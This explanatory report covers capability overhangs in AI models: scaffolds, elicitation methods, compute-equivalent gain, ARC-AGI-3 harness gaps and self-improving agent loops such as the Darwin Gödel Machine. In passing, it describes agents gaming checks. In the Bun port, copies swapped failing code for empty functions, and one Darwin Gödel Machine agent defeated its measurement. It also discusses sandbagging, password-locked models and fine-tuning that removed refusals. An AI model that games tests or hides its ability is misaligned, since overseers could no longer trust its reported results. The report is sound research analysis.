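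Sumner himself contributed a lot. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the old structure. He first spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, then tried the process on three files. He spent most of the 11 days reading outputs and changing the instructions. He banned certain version-control commands after copies ran them and interfered with each other's work. When copies replaced code that wouldn't compile with empty functions, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Finally, he checked that the tests were really running and decided to accept the result.

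Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced despite passing the tests. All have since been fixed, and they were mostly in places where code looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent. But Willison (2026) looked inside a released copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which confirms that the new version is in use.

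Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year, and says the team would never have done it. The rewrite was thus an action that had always been possible but would have taken too much engineering time. It is weak evidence of an overhang in an existing model, though, because he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 and did not try the same process with an older one.

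### Bad scaffold or weak model?

Developers often attribute an agent's poor performance to its scaffold. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and its worst loss came from selling metal cubes for less than they had cost. After a discussion with staff, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. Anthropic thought that many of the mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and easier business tools.

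In a second phase, Anthropic added tools for setting reminders and taking payment before ordering goods, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the agents still fell for manipulation and made legal mistakes. But Anthropic had also moved to newer models, so the improvement doesn't show that the original scaffold caused the earlier losses. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools would have tested this better.

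People have had the same argument about AI Village, a public project that gives several models their own computers, a shared chat and goals such as raising money for charity. Some observers blame the agents' blunders mainly on poor elicitation, because such errors are far less common in Claude Code, which Anthropic has put much more effort into. Others reply that models are worse at operating a computer through its screen than at writing code, so the comparison shows little about the scaffold. They also argue that better scaffolding often achieves less than waiting six months for the next model.

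Part of the disagreement is about what counts as elicitation. Claude Code's advantage comes partly from extra training on coding, and similar training for shopkeeping or screen use would change the weights. Only the part of the performance gap that better tools and prompts could close counts as overhang, and neither project has measured that part separately.

The value of a scaffold also depends on the model, so there may be no single answer. Goemans and colleagues argue that simple scaffolds help less as models improve, while complex ones with many tools and steps can help more. A chief executive agent might therefore have helped Sonnet 3.7 only a little and its successors a good deal.

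### What limits action

Small chances of error add up over a long run. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one uncorrected error spoils the result, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. If a check catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, these figures rise to about 90% and 61%. The Bun project's compiler and tests provided such checks. Anthropic found that even minor software failures could derail long-running agents, and built its system to resume from the point of failure instead of starting again.

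An agent running a shop can't check its decisions as quickly and clearly as a compiler checks code. If it changes a price, it has to wait for customers to respond, and the weather may affect sales more than the new price does. Faster thinking helps little when most of the time is spent waiting. If an agent thinks for an hour and then waits a week for a laboratory result, thinking ten times faster shortens the whole cycle by about half a percent. More copies of the agent can run more experiments at once if there is enough equipment, but they can't speed up a series in which each experiment depends on the previous one.

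Permissions also prevent some useful actions, often for good reason. An owner might want a shopkeeping agent to sign contracts without asking, but not while customers can still talk it into bad ones. Restrictions can even improve results, because a scaffold may allow actions its developers didn't foresee. The copies of Claude working on Bun made better progress after Sumner removed some of their commands, so the best set-up in the overhang formula isn't always the one that allows the most actions.

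This much activity is too expensive for most tasks. A company choosing a supplier may find it worth paying for fifteen times the tokens of a chat, but few people would pay that much to choose a restaurant.

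## How the gap is measured, and how large it is

Nobody can try every set-up, so measurements give only a lower bound on a capability overhang. One good result proves that a gap existed, but failed attempts are only weak evidence against one, because an untried prompt or tool might have worked. Often the only certain upper bound is the trivial one that no set-up can score above 100%.

*When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reports a test of eight remedies for an AI agent that had failed a set of tasks in utilization management, which means reviewing whether a patient's treatment is justified. The remedies included maximum reasoning effort, about 32,000 tokens of thinking, worked examples and a debate among several agents. None of them fixed a single task, and they often broke tasks that the agent had previously got right. The transcripts showed that the agent had read the relevant evidence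 and still reached the wrong decision. The paper calls this a judgment ceiling, which may be correct, but the failure of eight remedies doesn't prove that every other set-up would fail too.

A failed search for a better set-up rules out little. If an evaluator picks 20 set-ups at random from a large pool and none of them helps, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the pool would help. She learns nothing about set-ups outside the pool, and the best one may not have been thought of yet.

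The lower bound can also be too high if the evaluator reports the best score from many set-ups. Suppose that 20 set-ups are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. If their luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, and the extra nine points will disappear on new tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports a related problem from that year's contest on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. One entrant found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, and that entry's best run had all of its extra scaffolding switched off.

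### Ways to look for unused ability

The most direct method is to run the same weights in two scaffolds and compare the scores. This assumes that both runs use the same tasks, grading and budget, and that neither scaffold contains the solution. It also helps to know whether the developer trained the model to work in one of the scaffolds, as Anthropic may have done with Claude Code.

Some measurements of the gap change only the instruction. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) scored models on restraint in giving advice. GPT-5 scored 5.91 by default, while comparable models scored between 8.0 and 8.9. When explicitly told to show restraint, GPT-5 scored 9.32. The paper argues that one instruction could not have restored an ability the model had lost. That seems right, but the instruction also told the model what the graders wanted, so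 the test is better evidence of GPT-5's habits than of a hidden skill.

Rewording a question is an even smaller change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared the share of questions that models got right in one wording with the share they got right in at least one of several wordings. The second share was higher for every model, with the widest gap for models of middling ability and a narrower one for the strongest. Like pass@k, the second share includes some lucky guesses.

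According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, evaluators who rely on prompts assume that the model has no remaining habit that makes it do worse in the test than it could. Such a habit could be avoiding harmful subjects, imitating what an ordinary person would write, or deliberately underperforming (*sandbagging*). Training a model to help with every request removes the habit only if it also shows up during that training.

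Evaluators can also apply a new technique to an old model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) give an example in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. LATS, a scaffold developed after GPT-3.5, searches over many partial solutions and tests the code as it goes. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, using roughly 80 times the usual inference compute. This method assumes that the improvement came from the technique and not from anything its designers had since learned about the test. It also requires the old model to be available, and it may not be once a company withdraws it.

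Light fine-tuning is an indirect test for latent abilities because it changes the weights. Using it this way requires assuming that a very small change can bring out an existing ability but is too small to encode a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

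A hundred parameters of 16 bits each can store 200 bytes, about as much as a long sentence. That is too little to teach a model algebra but enough to tell it to do algebra, so the result is good evidence that much of the ability was already there. But "up to half" describes the best cases, and the researchers measured the gap against a fully fine-tuned model, so the figure does not show how far anyone could improve on that model. *Bits That Count* uses the same idea to distinguish elicited abilities from taught ones, by measuring how much generalisable information a model takes in during training. For elicited abilities, a few bits in a single example were often enough to produce a large part of the model's best performance.

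Heavier fine-tuning also relies on assumptions. Redwood Research points out that training on human demonstrations can fail when the model's best strategy differs from a human's. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so an agent trained to work like a person might do worse.

With all these methods, evaluators don't know the true size of the gap they are looking for. Researchers have therefore built models with a known hidden ability to see which methods find it. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and Krueger stress-tested elicitation on "password-locked" models, which show certain abilities only when the prompt includes a password. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues also trained such models for *The Elicitation Game* (2025), then tried to bring out the hidden abilities without the password. According to the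 paper's summary, fine-tuning worked best. Giving the model worked examples or writing the first words of its answer did reasonably well, but steering its internal activity while it ran was not effective.

These experiments assume that an artificial lock resembles the reasons real models underperform. That assumption may be fair for refusals or sandbagging, but it seems poor for conclusions a model has never drawn, because the model has no finished ability to unlock.

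### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a maths test and a ten-point gain on a medical test may differ greatly in importance. Davidson and colleagues therefore translated gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of compute $C$ reaches performance $p^*$ with some enhancement, and that a model without the enhancement would need compute $C'$ to reach the same performance. Then

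$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model scores 40% on a test, and a new prompt raises this to 54%. Without the prompt, a model trained with ten times as much compute scores 60%, so a tenfold increase is worth 20 points. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, the 14 points from the prompt are worth

$$10^{14/20} \approx 5$$

times the compute. The prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

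The answer depends heavily on how much extra training would have helped. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the same 14 points would correspond to about a 630-fold increase. A large figure can therefore mean that the enhancement is very good or that larger models hardly improve on that test.

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published results, looking for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it.

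| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain on a favourable test | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | about 9 | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS, the search scaffold | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| A trained verifier choosing from 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
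| Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, search and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | about the same |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%, although these figures leave out human labour. The methods in the first three rows of the table leave all weights fixed, so their gains measure an overhang directly. Toolformer, by contrast, changes the model's weights, and the verifier is a second, fine-tuned model.

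The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it acknowledges most of its own weaknesses. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method looks best. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on some tests, but it did not improve translation much, even with a translation tool. The figure for step-by-step reasoning came from comparing two sizes of Google's PaLM model. The larger one was undertrained for its size, which made the gain look bigger, and newer models gave smaller estimates.

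The largest estimates are the least reliable. For a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned maths and science papers, the direct comparison on the MATH benchmark gave a gain of at least 67-fold, while the logarithmic formula gave 1,700-fold, or 1.2 million-fold with majority voting added. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high. The thousandfold gain from specialised data that Goemans and colleagues quote may well come from the same kind of extrapolation.

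Multiplying the gains together would also be a mistake. The product for worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a verifier is more than 6,000, but all three may help with the same problems. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining such techniques but had too little data to measure them.

Later work has not produced a reliable overall figure. A newsletter from Epoch AI reviews estimates of how quickly better software reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The estimates range from a factor of about 1.1 to about 300 per year, and none fully captures improvements made after the initial training, because companies publish too little about the compute they use at this stage. The newsletter gives a guess of around a factor of 10 per year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50.

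### Large and small differences between scaffolds

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra produced one of the largest gaps reported for a single set of weights. It was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, where the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports the model's results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it grows too long.

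The headline scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter at a lower setting. A fair comparison has to compare scores at the same effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
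| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The gap was 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. The better set-up was also cheaper at every effort level, so a larger budget does not explain the gap.

ARC Prize cautions that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with the features its own developer built for it. Many people missed this distinction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9% circulated next to the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. ARC Prize also says that the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and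 clear goals, and that it does not claim Astra is AGI, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the probable cause in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two features, with a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. In this report's terms, this was mostly a data gap, because the missing information was the model's own earlier reasoning.

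OpenAI trains its models with both features on and uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding software, so people who used those products were not missing the 25 points. The overhang existed only relative to the benchmark's set-up. Its size is better evidence of how wrong an outside test can be than of how much better an ordinary user could do.

Differences on software tasks are usually much smaller. Claude Opus 4 reportedly scored about 67% on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test, with a scaffold that offered little more than a command line, compared with 74% for its best reported result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise found differences of at most 8 points between harnesses. Better scaffolds probably add little on these tasks because a command line already lets a model read files, change them and run tests, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 harness withheld something the model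 needed on every move.

OpenAI also found little left to elicit when it tried to make one of its own models as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning gpt-oss before its weights were released for anyone to download. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the model to hack using reinforcement learning on 264 security challenges, but its score on harder, professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. Training it to imitate a stronger model's successes added no more than four points, and neither did either of two ways of choosing among several attempts. Most of the remaining failures came from general problems such as managing time poorly and giving up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already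 trained the model extensively on these skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more training on hacking did little.

In biology, by contrast, the released model scored zero on one set of free-response questions because it refused to answer them. After training that removed the refusals and improved its web browsing, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Some of that gain came from new learning, but much of it was ability that the refusals had hidden.

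Even the hacking result depends on how many attempts the model gets. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That would be a large inference gap for someone who can work unseen on their own copy of a program, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and small training sets, and they say that systems with subagents or specialised tools might do better. They work for OpenAI, and their results contributed to its decision to release the model, so an independent test would be valuable.

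### Is the gap growing?

Researchers have argued about how large the gap is since GPT-5 came out in 2025. One side holds that AI companies study each generation too little because they are racing to build the next. Most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after its release, and since then far more work has gone into improving new models than into exploring old ones. Being unable to think of a task that better prompts or scaffolds would unlock today is weak evidence against a gap, because in three years people will know much more about how to use the same models.

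Their opponents think that the gap has held steady or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now systematically finds the improvements that people once found by writing prompts by hand. On tasks like those in training, a model should already perform close to its best at the inference budget used in training. Much larger budgets might give today's models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but would cost too much to be practical. Some who work with the models every day add that the failures they see, such as missing a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, seem to come from shallow thinking rather than poor instructions. When a carefully written prompt does help, part of the intelligence comes from the person who wrote it.

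In Yue and colleagues' tests, trained models with one attempt still fell far short of their base models with hundreds. The argument from training is therefore a reason to expect a limited gap at ordinary inference budgets, but it is weak evidence about large ones. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is a personal guess based on the returns from existing methods, and critics replied that heavy inference can be worth its price today and still leave plenty of room for improvement. AISI has since found that newer models benefit more from high token limits, so a guess about GPT-5 may not hold for its successors.

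That guess is at least compatible with the older survey. If better software makes training 10 times more efficient each year, 6 to 12 months of software progress corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 3 to 10. But Epoch AI's range for that yearly rate is wide enough that the gain could be as low as 1.4 or as high as 50.

Both sides accept that models may underperform on messy tasks with no quick way to check the result, since reinforcement learning needs something to reward. The results for gpt-oss fit this fairly well, as there was little to gain on hacking challenges that a program can mark. The sceptics have proposed a good test, which is whether any set-up can bring the best models from 6, 12 and 18 months ago up to today's level. CORE-Bench offers one small piece of evidence for the sceptics, since moving to Claude Code helped Claude Opus 4.5 but not the older Opus 4.1.

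### How new models absorb old scaffolds

A gap can also close because the next model no longer needs the prompt or scaffold that helped the previous one. In 2022, people had to ask a model to reason step by step, and doing so could improve performance as much as a ninefold increase in training compute. Developers then trained models to reason this way without being asked, and the prompt lost most of its value. A scaffold can lose its value in the same way when developers run a model in it, keep the successful attempts, and train the next model on them until it can do the same work without the scaffold.

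The stronger model can then use scaffolds that its predecessor could not. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all, and step-by-step prompts helped large models more than small ones. These results fit the view of Goemans and colleagues that simple scaffolds help less as models improve, while complex ones can help more.

The ARC-AGI-3 results may show this happening with memory. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a third as much in the official harness as it did with its reasoning preserved, while GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, scored nearly two-thirds as much. ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact and used its own shorthand for game states and planned moves, so it may have depended less on the harness for memory. Yet Astra's gap was larger in points, at 36 compared with 25 for Sol. The comparison is rough because Sol's scores come from the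 public games and Astra's from a separate set that ARC Prize does not publish in full.

Astra could also build some of the tools that people used to supply. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or notepad.

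## Systems that rewrite their own prompts and code

The tools GPT-6 Astra wrote during a game helped it in that game. A system that rewrites its own scaffold (the program around the model) can keep the improvement, because every later task runs on the new version. Note-writing memory is a mild form of this, since it changes what the model reads but not the scaffold.

### From proofs to tests

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest version of such a system, the Gödel machine. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change raises its expected utility, a measure of how well it expects to achieve its goal. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had a workable implementation until strong language-model agents arrived, and systems built on those agents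 have mostly dropped the proof.

A proof that a coding agent would do better with a tool for running tests would need a mathematical description of how the model reacts to the tool, and nobody has one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang and Hu who developed ACE) points out that the effect depends on the model's training and on the task, so a tool that suits one set-up may confuse an agent in another. The paper's system instead tries each change and measures the result. This gives weaker assurance than a proof, because a test covers only the tasks in it and a harmful change can pass by luck.

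### The general algorithm

Most current systems follow roughly these steps:

1. Start an archive with one version of the agent and its score on a set of test tasks.
2. Pick a version from the archive as the parent.
3. Show a model the parent's prompt or code, along with records of tasks it failed.
4. Have the model propose a change and write it.
5. Run the new version on the test tasks.
6. Add the new version to the archive if it meets some standard, and discard it otherwise.
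7. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then use the best version.

The archive helps because a useful change doesn't always raise the score at once. A system that keeps only its latest version has to build on its mistakes, while one that always builds on its best version may never build on a weaker version that is two changes away from something much better.

The Darwin Gödel Machine balances these concerns with a formula. If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of the test tasks and already has $n$ working children, its weight is

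$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

and the program picks parents with probability proportional to $w$. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has neglected. An agent that scores 40% and has no children gets a weight of 0.27, while one that scores 50% but has four children gets 0.10.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately simple agent. It ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. For Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini did the exercises while Claude wrote the changes to the agent. The models' weights stayed fixed.

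A third model, OpenAI's o1, read the failure records and selected what to improve. Because o1 was not part of the agent, "self-improving" slightly overstates what the agent did on its own.

Each run produced 80 new agents, one per iteration. To limit costs, each agent was first tested on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it still worked. Only the most promising SWE-bench agents were tested on all 200 tasks. Any agent that could still edit code entered the archive, however low its score, and about half of the new agents on SWE-bench qualified. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

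The score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best human-built open-source agent using the same model, among those the benchmark's organisers had checked, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On 50 Polyglot exercises, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full set of exercises, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. The search had picked the best agent by its score on those 50 exercises, so an agent could win partly by luck.

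Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it removed or changed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

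Without an archive the system barely improved. The third row is the most informative about self-improvement, because the unimproved starting agent wrote all the changes in that run and still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Letting better agents write the changes added the other 11. The two runs had the same number of iterations but different budgets, since the run in the third row cost only about $10,000. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there was fairly stable.

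The best scaffolds also worked with models that had played no part in the search, though not equally well.

| Model doing the tasks | Test | Starting scaffold | Best scaffold from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Polyglot | 35.6% | 36.8% |

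On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows a very large overhang relative to the starting scaffold. It did no better than its predecessor with that scaffold, but gained 40 points with one that the search had fitted to the predecessor. On Polyglot, the two Claude models each solved only about three more exercises. Zhang and colleagues interpret all these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, which seems right for SWE-bench but not for Polyglot.

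The two winning scaffolds transferred unequally between tests. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one the search had produced for Polyglot. The Polyglot scaffold scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench. Fixing bugs in large projects may require more from a scaffold than writing short programs does.

### One change, from failure to score

The starting agent's editor was a serious handicap because the model had to write out a whole file again to change one line, and any mistake could damage unrelated code.

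After a failed attempt, o1 received the record of the agent's work, the bug report, the agent's proposed fix, and the official tests with their results. It was instructed to find one improvement that would help with any project. In at least two cases, it wrote a feature request for smaller edits that would leave the rest of a file unchanged. The chosen parent then received the request as an ordinary programming task, with its own code as the project.

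The parents carried out these requests differently. Agent 6 kept the old overwriting command and added ways to edit by line number or by fragments of text, with a check that rejected an edit if the file had changed too much. It scored 23.3%. Agent 24 replaced overwriting with a `str_replace` command, which takes the old text and the new text from the model and makes the swap only if the old text appears exactly once in the file. Otherwise, it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged. Agent 24 scored 40.5%, and the eventual winner descended from it. The comparison is rough, because Agent 24 had also inherited the ability to view part of a file and, judging by the scores, appears to have taken a longer test.

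Engineers had already found the Darwin Gödel Machine's solution. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified using a simple scaffold with a command line and an editor that had a `str_replace` command. The model may even have learned the design in training. The Darwin Gödel Machine is good evidence that a search can close a known gap without human direction, but weaker evidence that a search can find gaps that skilled people have missed.

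### Other versions of the loop

GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and others published in July 2025, rewrites only prompts. A model reads transcripts of its attempts, including error messages, and describes how the prompt should change. This uses more of the available information than reinforcement learning does, because a transcript can show why an attempt failed, while a reward is only a number. Agrawal and his colleagues reported beating reinforcement learning by up to 20% with as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. GEPA also chooses parents differently, from the prompts that do best on at least one training example, so a prompt with a poor average can be kept if it solves something the others can't.

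Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses the same loop to improve a solution to a problem rather than the agent itself. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator scores each version. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous method from 1969. It also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%. Faster training helps to build the next model, but it doesn't draw on unused capability in the current one.

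Later systems change the search. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by its whole line of descendants. This addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, which uses only an agent's own score and its number of children. The winning SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents. Live-SWE-Agent, also in the survey, skips the separate search and builds new tools while it works on a task.

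Two systems from 2026 expand what the loop can rewrite. Meta-Harness uses a language model to revise and optimise a harness end to end. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the edits. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, parts of that procedure are fixed, such as the rule for choosing parents. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) note in *SIA* that neither system changes the model's weights.

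### What the changes consist of

Hebbar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Hexo Labs, say that scaffold changes mostly apply good software practice, such as reading outputs correctly and retrying after errors. They think such changes rarely add reasoning about the subject that the base model couldn't produce with any prompt. They present this as a recurring observation about the field and illustrate it with their three tasks, but they don't count the changes of each kind.

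Zhang and colleagues print the six changes that led to their best SWE-bench agent, which allows a rough check:

1. Reject a fix that is empty or changes only test files, and try again.
2. View a chosen range of lines.
3. Replace an exact piece of text.
4. Summarise the earlier conversation when it no longer fits in the context.
5. Produce up to three fixes, run the project's existing tests on each, and pick the best.
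6. Show the model its earlier fixes and their test results before it tries again.

None of these contains knowledge about a particular kind of bug, so the list largely supports Hebbar and colleagues. But the last two do more than housekeeping, because they use repeated attempts and a verifier to close part of the inference gap, which also takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues confirm that their better agents generally cost more to run, so the rise from 20% to 50% doesn't measure the overhang at a fixed budget.

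The best evidence against the housekeeping view comes from SIA itself, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites the scaffold around a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b. One task was to choose the correct charge, out of 191, for a Chinese criminal case. The rewritten scaffold trained a small statistical classifier on thousands of labelled cases, using the character sequences that best distinguished the charges. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% with no change to gpt-oss-120b.

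That scaffold supplied subject knowledge that the model had apparently been unable to use. However, much of the new ability was in the classifier, which Claude had helped design. Whether this closed an overhang in gpt-oss-120b depends on how much of the model's work a scaffold can take over before the two together count as a new model.

| SIA task | Starting scaffold | Rewritten scaffold | Rewritten scaffold and new weights |
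|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a criminal charge | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of a program for an AI chip, in microseconds | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Cleaning up noisy gene data, score from 0 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The last column shows the results when SIA also trained the model with reinforcement learning after the scaffold stopped improving. Training made by far the largest difference on the chip program, where Hebbar and colleagues say it taught the model design patterns that no scaffold change had produced. But the combined system also used more computation, because the training was added to the scaffold search. On the gene data, the decisive addition was two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. A person could have put those lines in the scaffold, so the scaffold search probably missed an easy improvement rather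 than reaching the limit of the old weights. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off: extra scaffolding takes up context every time the model runs, while training can damage abilities the model already has. They propose alternating between the two, so that the model absorbs each scaffold extension as earlier models absorbed step-by-step prompting.

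### Where the loop breaks

A search can fit the test instead of improving the agent. In SIA's legal task, reinforcement learning rewarded programs for their accuracy on the test cases, so the 70.1% doesn't cleanly measure performance on new cases. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the 20-point rise, since picking the best of 1,000 equally good programs on 913 cases would add only about five points. But repeated training on the same scores can inflate the result by much more than luck would. Zhang and colleagues took a smaller risk by showing o1 the hidden tests. They read the changes and found no sign of memorised answers, and the transfer to other models on SWE-bench supports that finding. In another experiment with a different goal, though, one of their agents scored well by defeating the measurement without fixing the problem.

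The 200 SWE-bench tasks also came from only three Python projects, mostly Django. A change that suits those projects could be a poor choice elsewhere.

Noisy scores also make it hard to tell which version is better, because most single changes have small effects. Suppose one version has a true success rate of 40% and another has 43%. If their results are independent, the worse version will score higher on a 60-task test about one time in three. Ranking them correctly 95% of the time would take roughly 1,500 tasks per version, which would cost nearly $9,000 each at Zhang and colleagues' price of $350 for 60 tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the noise, since some tasks are hard for both. Even so, a search that runs only 60 tasks per version can reliably detect only large improvements, such as a better editor.

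An average score can also hide damage. A change that fixes five tasks and breaks three raises the average, even though the three may matter more to the user. When Zhang and colleagues ran their search only on Python exercises, the resulting agent was slightly better at Python but worse at other languages than one from a search on all of them. It still did far better in those other languages than the starting agent, so the narrower search only made the improvement smaller. GEPA offers some protection by keeping prompts that excel on single examples, but someone still has to choose one prompt to use at the end.

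Many subjects have no suitable test. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% improved against something a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They separately counted 55 improvement loops, of which 53 were in fields where people can settle results by running code, simulating or reproducing a published finding. Law had one loop, for choosing criminal charges, and history and philosophy had none. Tan and colleagues devised the classification themselves and use it to argue for a system they built, but it fits the evidence that extra computation helps most where feedback is quick and clear.

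### A statistical limit

Even a good test can't guarantee progress if the system is allowed to grow without limit. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove a version of this claim in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They measure the flexibility of a family of programs by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which every possible set of yes-or-no answers has a matching program in the family.

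The sign of a polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on ten points along a line. A perfect score on ten points then means nothing, because the polynomial would have matched random labels equally well. A system that raises the degree whenever this improves its score can always fit the data it has, so its score stops being a guide to how it will do on new data.

The theorem concerns the set of all programs that the system could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. If this set has a finite VC dimension, enough data will let the system choose a nearly optimal program from it, whatever the distribution of tasks. If the dimension is infinite, no amount of data is enough for every distribution. Keeping each version simple isn't sufficient, because a program that prints one stored list of answers is very simple, but a system that can turn itself into any such program can match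 any answer key.

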